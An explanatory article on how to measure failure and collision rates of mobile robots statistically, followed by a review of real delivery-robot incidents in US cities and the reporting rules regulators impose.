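After a test with no failures, testers usually want only an upper limit. For path A, they can look for the rate $p$ at which ten clean runs in a row would have just a 5% chance of happening. Solving $(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$ gives 26%. (This is slightly lower than the 28% in the table because it allows for error in one direction only.)

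Larger physical tests have the same problem. *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight control programs on a wheeled robot moving among volunteers in a laboratory. Each program ran five times in each of eight situations, for a total of 320 runs. The program the paper calls most reliable succeeded in all 40 of its runs, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 7%. A simpler version of it failed once in 40 runs, so the test barely distinguishes the two.

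### Why a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 runs

The same reasoning shows how long a test has to be. If a robot fails with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} ,$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the exact answer is 2,995 runs.

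After $n$ runs without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

Bigazzi and colleagues took more than ten hours to run 50 trials. At that pace, 3,000 trials would take at least 600 hours, or 15 40-hour weeks. One failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 4,700, and two to about 6,300. *CORE-RL* (2026) lists the runs needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, a much easier target: 45 with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

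A good robot can easily fail a test like this. If its true failure rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the target, it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If it fails and the developer changes the software to fix the problem, the count should start again, since the earlier runs tested a different program.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) objects to relying on clean runs alone when testers already know something about the risk. If they had earlier evidence equivalent to 1,000 clean runs, for example from a nearly identical robot, they would need only about 2,000 more, which would save 200 hours. But it is hard to decide how many runs the earlier evidence should count as, and manufacturers have an incentive to overestimate, so testers should publish the result with and without that evidence.

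### Failures that happen in the same places

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probability of failure in another. But a robot that gets stuck in a doorway once will probably get stuck there again.

In the 2021 test, four of the seven hard failures happened on path E, but if all five paths had been equally hard, there would still have been about an 11% chance of one path having at least four. The success counts are stronger evidence that the paths differed in difficulty. The robot succeeded 10, 8, 5, 5 and 2 times on the five paths, and equally hard paths would produce such an uneven result only about three times in 1,000.

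The physical runs by Trepella and colleagues show a similar pattern. Thirteen of the 42 failures happened in one of the eight situations, a narrow turn with a person coming the other way. One program failed in four of its five runs there but in only four of its other 35. It had stopped partway round the corner just as the person appeared.

In *ROBOVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) measured this on a much larger scale. They simulated a TurtleBot 4 in five building layouts, varied the route, obstacles, sensor noise and software settings to create 5,480 variants, and ran each variant 20 times. In the safety tests, 10,065 of 25,966 runs failed. Of those failures, 94% came from variants that failed all 20 times, mostly because there were many obstacles or one appeared in the robot's path.

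A "failure" in that test was a near miss, such as passing within about 22 centimetres of the flat side of a box 0.8 metres wide. Some variants may have failed every time because they had no wider route. The published counts cover only 69% of the 37,440 safety runs that the variants should have produced. Pasch and colleagues left out runs that failed at start-up, which presumably explains most of the difference.

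Failures were less concentrated in the other two parts of the campaign. Variants that always failed accounted for only 33% of failures in the tests with degraded sensors and 35% in the tests of how closely the robot followed the best path. Random sensor errors can make a robot fail in one run and succeed in the next, even on the same route.

Statisticians can convert repeated trials into an equivalent number of independent ones:

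$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} ,$$

where $m$ is the number of repeats in each place and $\rho$ measures how similar the results in one place are. It is 0 if the place makes no difference and 1 if every repeat in a place ends the same way.

For hard failures in the 2021 test, $\rho$ is about 0.09, so the 50 trials gave about as much information as 27 independent ones. That widens the interval from 7–26% to about 5–31%. This estimate is rough because the test used only five paths. In the RoboVAST safety runs, the published counts imply that $\rho$ was at least 0.9, so 20 repeats of a variant gave about as much information on the overall failure rate as a single run.

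Testers should therefore add new places and situations before they add repeats. Suppose a robot always gets stuck in one in ten of the places in a building and nowhere else. A tester who picks five places at random and runs the robot 20 times in each has a 59% chance of missing every bad place. In that case, the tester would record no hard failures in 100 runs and conclude, by the rule of three, that the rate is below 3%, when it is 10%. A tester who runs the robot once in each of 100 places would almost certainly find the problem.

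Repeats are still useful for finding out why a robot failed. Pasch and colleagues chose 20 repeats because that is enough to separate variants that nearly always fail from those that nearly always succeed, though it leaves a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points either way. Someone testing a physical robot could run it once in every place, then repeat the test in the places where it failed. The overall failure rate should come only from the first round, because the second includes only places where the robot has already failed.

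The overall rate also depends on how often the robot will use each path. The 2021 figure of 14% gives all five paths equal weight. A robot with the same per-path failure rates would have a hard failure rate of 3.5% if it made 80% of its runs on path A and split the rest evenly among the other four, or 34% if it made 80% on path E instead.

Testers can also create dependence by accident. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes an analysis that counted 3,200 overlapping recordings as independent when they came from only four. The project now reports the number of independent units beside every interval. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) warns about tests in which a robot does several jobs in a row without a reset, because each job depends on how the last one left the room. For example, a delivery robot that knocks a chair into a corridor makes its next delivery harder. The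 tester should treat such a run as one unit.

### The same bumps per run, per kilometre and per hour

Exposure is the amount of operation over which testers count failures. The seven hard failures in 2021 amount to 14 per 100 runs, about 26 per kilometre of planned route, or 0.7 per hour of testing. Because the robot moved so slowly, its failure rate looks very high per kilometre but fairly low per hour.

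The choice of unit can reverse a comparison, as with Pokle and colleagues' two programs. This table converts the bumps on three of the 2021 paths, again leaving out hard failures.

| Path | Runs with a bump | Per run | Per km of route | Per hour of driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 10 | 30% | 79 | 6.1 |
| C | 7 of 9 | 78% | 131 | 4.4 |
| E | 6 of 6 | 100% | 238 | 5.0 |

Path A has the lowest bump rate per run and per kilometre but the highest per hour. The robot took about three minutes to complete path A and more than ten on each of the other two, where it spent much of its time exploring. These figures count each run with a bump once, so the true number of bumps per hour could be higher, especially on the longer runs.

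Someone who works in the corridor all day would probably care most about the rate per hour. The rule of three works with any of these units. For example, a company whose robots have driven 3,000 kilometres without injuring anyone can support a claim that the rate is below one injury per 1,000 kilometres, as long as its future routes are similar.

### Testing two robots from the same starts

Comparing two robots often takes more trials than people expect. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each program. That many trials give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist. By the same formula, showing that new software had halved the 2021 hard failure rate from 14% to 7% would take about 300 trials of each version. At the 2021 pace, that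 would take 120 hours.

Testers can reduce the number of trials needed to compare two robots by running both from the same starting points, with the same goals and obstacles. They then look only at the starts where the results differ. In this invented example, each robot makes one run from each of 50 starts.

| | Robot F bumps | Robot F doesn't bump |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot E bumps** | 7 | 8 |
| **Robot E doesn't bump** | 1 | 34 |

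Robot E has a bump rate of 30% and robot F has one of 16%. In 41 of the 50 starts, both robots had the same result, which doesn't help to separate them. If they were equally good, each of the other nine starts would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, is

$$2 \times \frac{1 + 9}{2^9} = 0.039 .$$

This calculation is McNemar's test. A standard test that ignores the pairing gives a probability of about 0.10, so pairing noticeably strengthens the evidence for robot F.

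Even a paired comparison can be inconclusive when the test is very small. *NavWAM* reports that its own program reached the goal from 19 of 24 starts (an interval of 60% to 91%) and that another program, OmniVLA, did so from 14 (39% to 76%). The evidence for a difference would be strongest if NavWAM's program succeeded from every start where OmniVLA did. The results would then differ at five starts, all in NavWAM's favour. If the two programs were equally good, the chance of all five favouring the same program would be 6.25%, so the comparison can't reach the usual 5% threshold.

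Testers comparing two programs should also alternate between them within a session. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a case in which a robot program succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and then, after an unrelated change to the laboratory, in none of eight from identical starts. If the testers had run a second program after the change, they might have credited it with a difference caused by the laboratory. Mulligan's testers therefore alternate between programs, using 50 shared starts kept out of the training data.

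### Stopping a comparison early

Testers often look at the results partway through and decide whether to continue. With an ordinary statistical test, this increases the risk of a false positive. If they check at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as a result passes the 5% threshold, the risk rises from 5% to about 14%.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, present STEP, a method that allows this kind of checking. The tester first sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false result. A computer then works out whether to stop or continue at every possible pair of success counts. STEP spreads the risk across the planned trials so that the total risk never exceeds the limit the tester set. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods of the same kind.

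| Robot arm task | Success rates compared | Trials of each before STEP reached a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate | 59% and 68% | no decision after 100 |
| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 225 |

The ranges reflect different maximum numbers of trials, and the cube task used a stricter limit of 1% on false results. STEP saves many trials when one program is much better than the other. It helps less when the two are close or when the event is rare, as in the cube task. Hard failures and bumps will often be rare too.

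A newer method, N-SCORE, can also use partial results. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give each trial a score from 0 to 1 and keep a running total that works like a gambler's winnings. It starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the tester multiplies it by

$$1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}) ,$$

where $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ are the two scores and $\xi$ is a stake between 0 and 1, chosen from earlier results. If the new program is no better than the old one, the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A tester who stops at 20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false result, however often they look.

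With a stake of 0.5, each trial in which only the new program succeeds multiplies the total by 1.5, so eight of these in a row are enough. If both programs succeed or both fail, the total doesn't change. With partial scores, a trial in which the new program completes 90% of the route and the old one completes 40% multiplies the total by 1.25. In tests on existing results, mostly from physical robot arms, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than methods that fix the number in advance.

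This gain comes partly from measuring average route completion instead of the hard failure rate. One program can complete more of the route on average than another and still get stuck more often. To compare hard failure rates, testers need to score each run as a hard failure or not, so they lose the benefit of partial scores. Both methods also assume independent trials, so ten repeats on one path can make their results misleading too.

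### What simulated runs can replace

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials. *TASC* (2026) ran 10,000 simulated episodes for each of three crowd sizes, which gave intervals within one percentage point of the measured rates. Pasch and colleagues simulated 1,800 hours of driving in about seven hours, using up to 1,920 processor cores.

Such a campaign can largely replace physical testing in the search for problems. The RoboVAST failures happened mostly at corners, in doorways and near walls, and rarely in open areas or straight corridors, even where the robot drove often. A physical tester could use a map of such failures to choose which places to try first.

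However, the narrow intervals apply only to the simulated world. *Collision-Free Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of robots with wheels on their legs, includes 2,800 simulated trials of seven tasks, but notes that the intervals describe random variation on a single reconstructed scene. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 881,500 simulated episodes with robot arms, but each group of tests had only ten tasks. When they resampled the tasks in one group, the leading program stayed first only 65% of the time. More episodes of the same ten tasks wouldn't have settled which program was best.

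More simulated runs also can't correct an error in the simulator, such as letting robots slide along walls, which inflated their scores. Pasch and colleagues tested one robot with one navigation system among simple boxes, and have not yet compared their results with real runs.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) is about combining a few physical trials with many simulated ones while keeping the interval for the real robot valid. One approach is to simulate the physical trials too and use the difference between the two failure rates as a correction. Suppose a robot has a hard failure rate of 6% in 10,000 simulated trials. The tester then runs 50 other trials both in simulation and on the physical robot. The physical robot has seven hard failures, and the simulator reproduces three of them and adds no others. The simulated rate was 8 percentage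 points too low in those 50 trials, so the corrected estimate is 14%. Its margin of error is about 7.5 points, compared with 9.6 from the physical trials alone.

The number of physical runs still limits what this method can show. Even if the simulator had matched the robot in all 50 runs, the two could disagree in up to 5.8% of all possible runs, by the same calculation as for a test with no failures. So 50 physical runs are too few for this method to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, even with a million simulated runs.

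## Stuck and colliding robots in public places, and what regulators can ask for

A fleet of delivery robots can make more trips in a day than Bigazzi and colleagues' office robot made in its whole test. These small wheeled machines carry restaurant meals along pavements at up to about 5 mph. Two Los Angeles companies, Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, run about 100 of them in Chicago, in a pilot the city approved in 2022.

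The public hears about robots in service getting stuck or hitting things mostly through news reports of dramatic cases. These reports rarely include the number of trips the robots made, which is needed to calculate a hard failure rate or a bump rate.

### Two broken bus shelters

On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot in Chicago drove into the side of a bus shelter and shattered the glass panel. Two days later, a Coco robot broke the glass of another shelter. The companies said nobody was hurt, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*.

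GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) reports the different causes the companies later gave. Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, said that three sensors had failed at once and that the glass was hard to see even in the robot's own video. Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations, said that no sensor had malfunctioned. He said that dull light had made the glass hard to detect, and that a remote operator had then decided to steer around a post by going through the shelter.

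Kashani called the triple failure unusual, because when one sensor fails the others usually make up for it. How unusual it is depends on whether the sensors fail for the same reason. If each of three sensors misses a glass panel once in 100 encounters, and the misses are independent, all three miss the same panel once in a million encounters. But if all three rely on light, very clean glass on a grey day could cause them all to miss it, and the rate could be close to one in 100.

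Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suspects that the light and the reflections off the glass contributed. Dirt and snow make a shelter's glass easier to detect in winter, but rain can wash it clean. A student in his laboratory is working on an ultrasonic sensor, which should help because sound bounces off glass. In Chua and colleagues' earlier indoor trials, Spot's software planned a path through a glass wall, and an operator had to stop the robot.

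In the Coco crash, the operator's decision was part of the cause. WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026) reports that a person always monitors each Coco robot, while Serve's robots mostly drive themselves. A city should therefore count all collisions, whether the robot or its operator was steering, because pedestrians are exposed to both. A developer comparing two versions of the software also needs to know who was steering in each collision.

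Both companies changed something afterwards. Serve's robots now slow down near bus shelters, and Coco told its operators never to drive through one.

### Injuries and disputed accounts

In Jersey City, New Jersey, a delivery robot made by Avride collided with a cyclist, Conor Shannon, who broke a shoulder and injured his head. A witness told News 12 that the robot had pulled into the street directly in Shannon's path (*New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'*, 2026). She blocked it with her leg and took photographs before it drove on. Shannon is suing Avride and Uber. Avride declined to discuss the case because of the lawsuit but said it programs its robots to follow traffic laws.

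The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor of AI incidents with software-written summaries. One entry, *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles*, attributes a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone to Serve and Coco robots. These injuries match Shannon's so closely that the entry almost certainly has the wrong city and the wrong companies. The entry also classifies the event as only a hazard, in a passage about humanoid robots that reports that nobody has been harmed. Anyone who counted injuries from such entries would attribute this one to the wrong fleets.

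Witnesses and companies also disagree about what happened. A man in Chicago said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus in autumn 2025 and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. In The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*, a Serve representative said the person had walked away with no visible marks, but that the company had later processed a claim. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* describes what may be the same accident, in which Anthony Jonas turned a corner, stumbled over a robot and hit an eyelid on the flag meant to make the robot easier to see.

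In September 2025, a Serve robot in West Hollywood got in the way of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and uses a mobility scooter. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), Chaney says the robot kept blocking him, then cut in front of him and stopped, so his scooter hit it. He says it then backed into him. In Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025), Serve says the robot tried to give way and then came to a full stop.

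Much of both accounts could be true. A robot that stops suddenly is safe only if the person behind it has enough room to stop too. A tester who ignored all contact with a stationary robot would leave out the first of the two impacts Chaney describes, although the sudden stop helped cause it.

Serve Robotics says on its website that its robots recognize mobility aids and will yield or leave the pavement rather than make anyone move. Chaney's video is evidence that the robots sometimes fail to do this. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that the video had more than 26 million views in under two weeks, but it records only one incident, so it can't be used to estimate how often the robots fail.

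### When a motionless robot is a hazard

In January 2026, a Coco robot stopped on railway tracks in Miami, and a passenger train destroyed it. Nobody was injured. The OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* gives a hardware fault as the cause. Software wrote this entry too, but News 12 mentions a robot that got stuck on tracks in Florida that month and was hit by a train.

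Some test rules, such as those in *Embodied-Navigator*, would have excluded this failure as an equipment fault. That is fair when comparing navigation software, but a train driver has to deal with the robot whatever the cause. A regulator should count every immobile robot and record the cause separately.

The danger from a robot stuck on a pavement depends on where it stops and who needs to get past. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide stops in the middle of a pavement 1.6 metres wide. It leaves half a metre on each side, which is enough for most people on foot but too little for a wheelchair 0.7 metres wide. The wheelchair user has to turn back or, if there is a dropped kerb nearby, go into the road. If the robot had stopped against the wall, it would have left a metre, enough for the wheelchair to pass, but either stop would count as one hard failure.

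People who signed a petition to pause the Chicago pilot complained mainly about obstruction, according to CBS News. They described robots stopping in the middle of pavements and crossings, and some of the people affected used wheelchairs, walkers or crutches.

A robot in the road can also harm someone who never comes near it. In Hollywood, an ambulance carrying a patient collided with a Coco robot, and a second ambulance had to complete the journey, according to CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported*. Caplin News' *'It's kind of adorable'* mentions a video of a delivery robot blocking an ambulance in Miami. A few minutes' delay could matter more to a patient than a light bump would to a pedestrian.

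*Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022) reports how often robots got stuck in ordinary use. Students followed small Kiwibot delivery robots through San José, California, for 12 hours in autumn 2021. In nine hours of observation, the robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times. They had some close calls with people, dogs and vehicles, but never hit anything.

The bump rate in San José was therefore zero, even though a robot got stuck about once an hour. The study was small, and by the rule of three, the true rate after 12 hours without a collision could still be as high as one every four hours. The robots are also five years old. But a city that asked only about collisions would have missed the main problem, which was robots getting stuck.

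Passers-by freed the robot every time, so an operator could record a completed delivery for a trip on which the robot got stuck and could not free itself. Freeing a robot can also put the helper at risk. One robot got caught in wires at an active construction site, and a worker went in to free it. Alexander worries that people might do the same on light rail tracks.

Some obstructions take more than one robot, so a test with a single robot can't reveal them. On 31 August 2026, a cluster of Coco robots blocked a pavement in Chicago, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Coco told ABC7 Chicago that an error had made several robots change route at once as they left their station, and that it had cleared them within minutes and fixed the routing (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026). Next City's *Could delivery robots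 help pay for better city sidewalks?* describes two robots in Miami that blocked each other until one backed away.

Coco deserves some credit for clearing the pavement quickly, because a blockage does more harm the longer it lasts. If four wheelchair users an hour pass a narrow spot, a five-minute blockage there will affect one of them about one time in three, while a two-hour blockage will affect about eight. Both blockages count equally toward the hard failure rate, so a regulator also needs to know how long each one lasted.

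### One broken shelter in a million miles

After its crash, Coco said that in more than a million miles of deliveries this was the first time one of its robots had collided with "a structure like this". Suppose the company's count is right, and treat the distance as exactly a million miles. One event gives a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 events per million miles. The true rate could be as low as one in 40 million miles or as high as one in 180,000. (The upper end is nearer 3.7 per million if the distance counts as the wait for a first crash, which is reasonable here because the crash prompted the statement.)

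The choice of category is a bigger problem. Coco defined it after the crash, and it leaves out the train in Miami and the ambulance in Hollywood. Imagine that there are 20 kinds of serious collision, each of which happens once in 10 million miles. After a million miles, the chance that at least one has happened is

$$1 - e^{-20 \times 0.1} = 0.86 .$$

The company could truthfully call the first serious collision the first of its kind, whichever kind it was. A reader might then assume a rate of one per million miles or lower, when the rate for all kinds of serious collision combined would be two per million miles.

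The rate also depends on which city is counted. Coco and Serve together drove nearly 30,000 miles on Chicago's pavements in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review. If they drove another 30,000 in early 2026 (an invented figure), two broken shelters in 60,000 miles would be about 33 per million miles. That rate is unfairly high, because it covers only the city where the crashes happened.

According to the same newspaper report, the two companies told the city about only a handful of safety incidents in 2025. If a handful means five, that is about 170 per million miles. That rate doesn't contradict Coco's claim, because it covers two companies and every kind of incident, including a robot recovered from a canal and three that somebody flipped over. With a list of incidents by type and the miles driven, readers could choose which types to count.

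A company could instead publish the share of deliveries it completes, but this success rate would count San José robots that strangers had set back on their wheels as successes. It would also count the robot that collided with Shannon, if that robot went on to reach its customer.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has much better evidence. *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used an existing category, injury crashes, and compared its rate with that of human drivers. Few delivery fleets could match the distance. A hundred robots driving day and night at 5 mph would cover about 4.4 million miles a year and need about 62 years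 to reach 270 million. It also isn't obvious what to compare them with, since a robot on a pavement could be replacing a trip by car, by bicycle or on foot.

### From a test result to a permit

Suppose a company applying for a permit says its robot had a hard failure rate of 3% and a bump rate of 2% in testing. This is a good argument for the permit only if the test resembles the street, the two rates correspond to actual harm, the city can justify a threshold, and the company reports its results honestly.

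No test fully matches conditions on the street. Kumar says that millions of things can go wrong on a pavement and that developers find them very hard to predict. For example, a tester might include a glass wall, but perhaps not a freshly washed one under a grey sky.

Making a street test safer for the public can also make it less informative. San Francisco Public Works' *ADD application* (2025), the form for companies that want to test delivery robots, restricts routes to districts zoned for production, design and repair, and keeps them off streets with many injuries. It also requires a clear path for pedestrians and people with disabilities. These precautions are sensible, but a clean record under them is weak evidence of how often a robot would get stuck or hit something on a crowded street full of restaurants.

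Officials in Washington, D.C. have dealt with this by making the first permit small. In *Testimony of DDOT Director, Sharon Kershbaum, on Bills 26-0244, 26-0245, and 26-0246* (Kershbaum, 2025), the head of the District Department of Transportation (DDOT) told the city's legislators that the department had paused new permits while it studied how the robots already in service behaved around pedestrians and wheelchair users. Kershbaum wanted rules based on "actual observed operations". One bill would have raised the weight limit from 90 pounds to 275, and the record of the lighter robots wouldn't have applied to robots three times as heavy.

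DDOT issued permits to Serve and Coco in July 2026. Its *District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery Devices* (2026) says all permitted companies had passed a field test involving pedestrians with disabilities. For the first three months, each may run at most 25 robots, in zones of up to one square mile. They can expand only if they have met the permit's terms.

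With this approach, the test only has to justify a small trial, which then provides a lot of evidence for the next step. If each of the 25 robots made ten deliveries a day, the fleet would make 22,500 in 90 days. If no robot hit a person in that time, the city could put the rate of such collisions on those streets below about 1 in 7,500 trips. The objection, which Shannon's lawyer makes about Jersey City, is that the people on the pavement become part of an experiment they never agreed to join.

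The rates are less closely linked to harm. The bump rate counts breaking a bus shelter the same as brushing a hedge, and the hard failure rate counts stopping on a railway line the same as stopping on a lawn. The bump rate also leaves out the robot's speed, which mattered a lot in the crash tests. A city would also need to know where each failure happened and what the robot hit.

The rates are still useful as an early warning. At the rate in San José, two days of watching would show that robots often got stuck.

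To justify a threshold, a city needs something to compare the robots with. Kashani argues that they make streets safer because each robot trip means one car trip fewer. This is a reasonable argument, and a city could check it. Let $r$ be the number of injuries per robot delivery, $c$ the number per car delivery and $s$ the share of robot deliveries that would otherwise have gone by car. If the remaining deliveries would have injured nobody, robots reduce injuries when

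$$r < s \times c .$$

If only half of the deliveries would have gone by car, a robot has to be more than twice as safe as a car per trip. Kashani's statement assumes that all of them would have gone by car ($s = 1$), but people interviewed for Alexander's study pointed out that robots might replace cargo bikes.

Even a robot that passed this test would move some of the risk from the road to the pavement. A wheelchair user who never orders food would bear more of that risk and get little in return. It is a political question how much of this is acceptable. In Chicago's 1st Ward, 83.7% of residents who answered a survey strongly disagreed with letting the robots expand across the ward, and the alderman, Daniel La Spata, refused the expansion. People who dislike the robots may have been more likely to answer, so the figure for all residents could be lower.

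Bad incentives may be a harder problem than dishonest reports. A company whose robots have poor contact sensors can truthfully report very few bumps, so a city that punishes every reported bump rewards that company and penalizes one with better sensors. The city would do better to punish failures to report, and to check the reports against video from randomly chosen trips and against what its own observers see.

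Complaints can serve as a check, but they don't measure a rate. The official who manages the robots in Santa Monica told Next City that complaints about Coco's 50 to 100 robots there were infrequent. This could mean the robots cause few problems, or that few people know where to complain. A petition against robots has the opposite bias because it mostly attracts people who already object to them.

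### What cities require now

Los Angeles and Washington ask operators for almost the same information. The Los Angeles transport department's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) and the District of Columbia Code's *Reporting requirements* (2023) each list seven items. These include the number of deliveries completed, the time, distance and route of each delivery, and a description of any collision with "any form of traffic or property". The other items concern customers, route maps, theft and hacking, and neither list includes robots that get stuck.

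| What an operator could report | On both lists? | What it is needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Trips started | no | both rates |
| Deliveries completed | yes | success rate |
| Time, distance and route | yes | failures per mile and per hour |
| Collisions | yes | bump rate |
| Trips that ended with the robot stuck or out of time | no | hard failure rate |
| Place and length of each blockage | no | harm to people who couldn't pass |
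| Remote takeovers and help from passers-by | no | failures hidden by a completed delivery |

Not knowing how many trips were started also affects the bump rate. Suppose a fleet starts 1,000 trips and completes 950, with a collision on 19 of the completed trips and 20 of the 50 others. The bump rate is 39/1,000, or 3.9%, but an operator who counted only completed deliveries would report 19/950, or 2%. Leaving out hard failures, as Bigazzi and colleagues seem to have done in 2021, causes the same problem.

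It is also unclear whether a pedestrian counts as "traffic". Washington closes part of this gap through its permits, which require companies to report any incident that damages property or injures a person or an animal, according to DDOT's *Personal Delivery Devices*. A light bump that doesn't injure a pedestrian might still go unreported.

The rules on stuck robots mostly concern removing them rather than counting them. Under the District of Columbia Code's *Operation of a personal delivery device*, a robot that has a technical failure or loses its connection must alert its operator. If the operator can't take control, the robot must stop off the roadway and the owner must remove it "promptly", though the law sets no time limit. This favours drivers over pedestrians, because the nearest place off the roadway is often the pavement. The law may not apply to a working robot that is stuck behind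 a row of bins.

The Los Angeles rules give an operator two hours to deal with a broken-down robot, starting only when the city notifies the company. They also forbid robots from waiting at kerb ramps, crossings, bus stops or anywhere else they would block pedestrians. Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* that nearby Glendale approved a one-year pilot in September 2026, with 30 robots for each of two companies. Councilmember Elen Asatryan pressed for a faster response to breakdowns.

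Other places use fines and insurance requirements. West Hollywood's first agreement with the companies, in 2020, included no penalties, but Next City reports that the new one fines them for blocking disabled access and for leaving the permitted area. According to Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*, Virginia requires at least $100,000 of liability insurance and gives robots the same rights and responsibilities as pedestrians. Insurance claims record injuries and damage, but a wheelchair user who had to turn back because a robot blocked the way is unlikely to file one.

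Los Angeles could probably start collecting both rates most easily. Its list of required information is explicitly open-ended, so the department could add trips started and hard failures without replacing the rules. Operators must already share location data around the clock in a standard format, which could reveal robots that have stopped for a long time away from a depot or a customer. They must also show that their apps give customers an estimated arrival time. The city could define a timeout as, say, twice that estimate, and count a robot as stuck if somebody had to move it by hand. A company that falsifies data can already lose its permit, and it can't reapply for at least a year.

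In Washington, the department could add the same items to its permit terms. It already requires Robot.com, formerly Kiwibot, to map obstacles on pavements, and the company collected about 35,000 data points in 2025, Next City reports. The same system could presumably log where the company's own robots blocked the pavement. But the law forbids the department to disclose operators' records to third parties, so residents couldn't see the results unless the city's legislators changed the law. Los Angeles also keeps data on individual robots confidential, though its department can combine the data into totals.

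Chicago's delivery robot pilot ends in May 2027 unless the City Council extends it or ends it earlier, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*, from October 2026. By that October, more than 4,600 people had signed a petition to pause the pilot. The companies must report injuries, and two city departments review their monthly reports. In December 2025, the city added a robot category to its 311 complaints line. The petition's organizer, Josh Robertson, wants the city to publish its safety and accessibility data and hold a public hearing.

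The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* explains that the two departments manage the pilot's terms, so they could probably ask for both rates before the vote. If the city's 100 or so robots each made ten trips a day, they would make about 30,000 trips a month, enough to measure a hard failure rate of 1% to within about 0.1 percentage points. The measurement would be somewhat less precise if the robots kept getting stuck in the same places, but the reports would show where those places are, and the city could close them to robots or fix the pavement.
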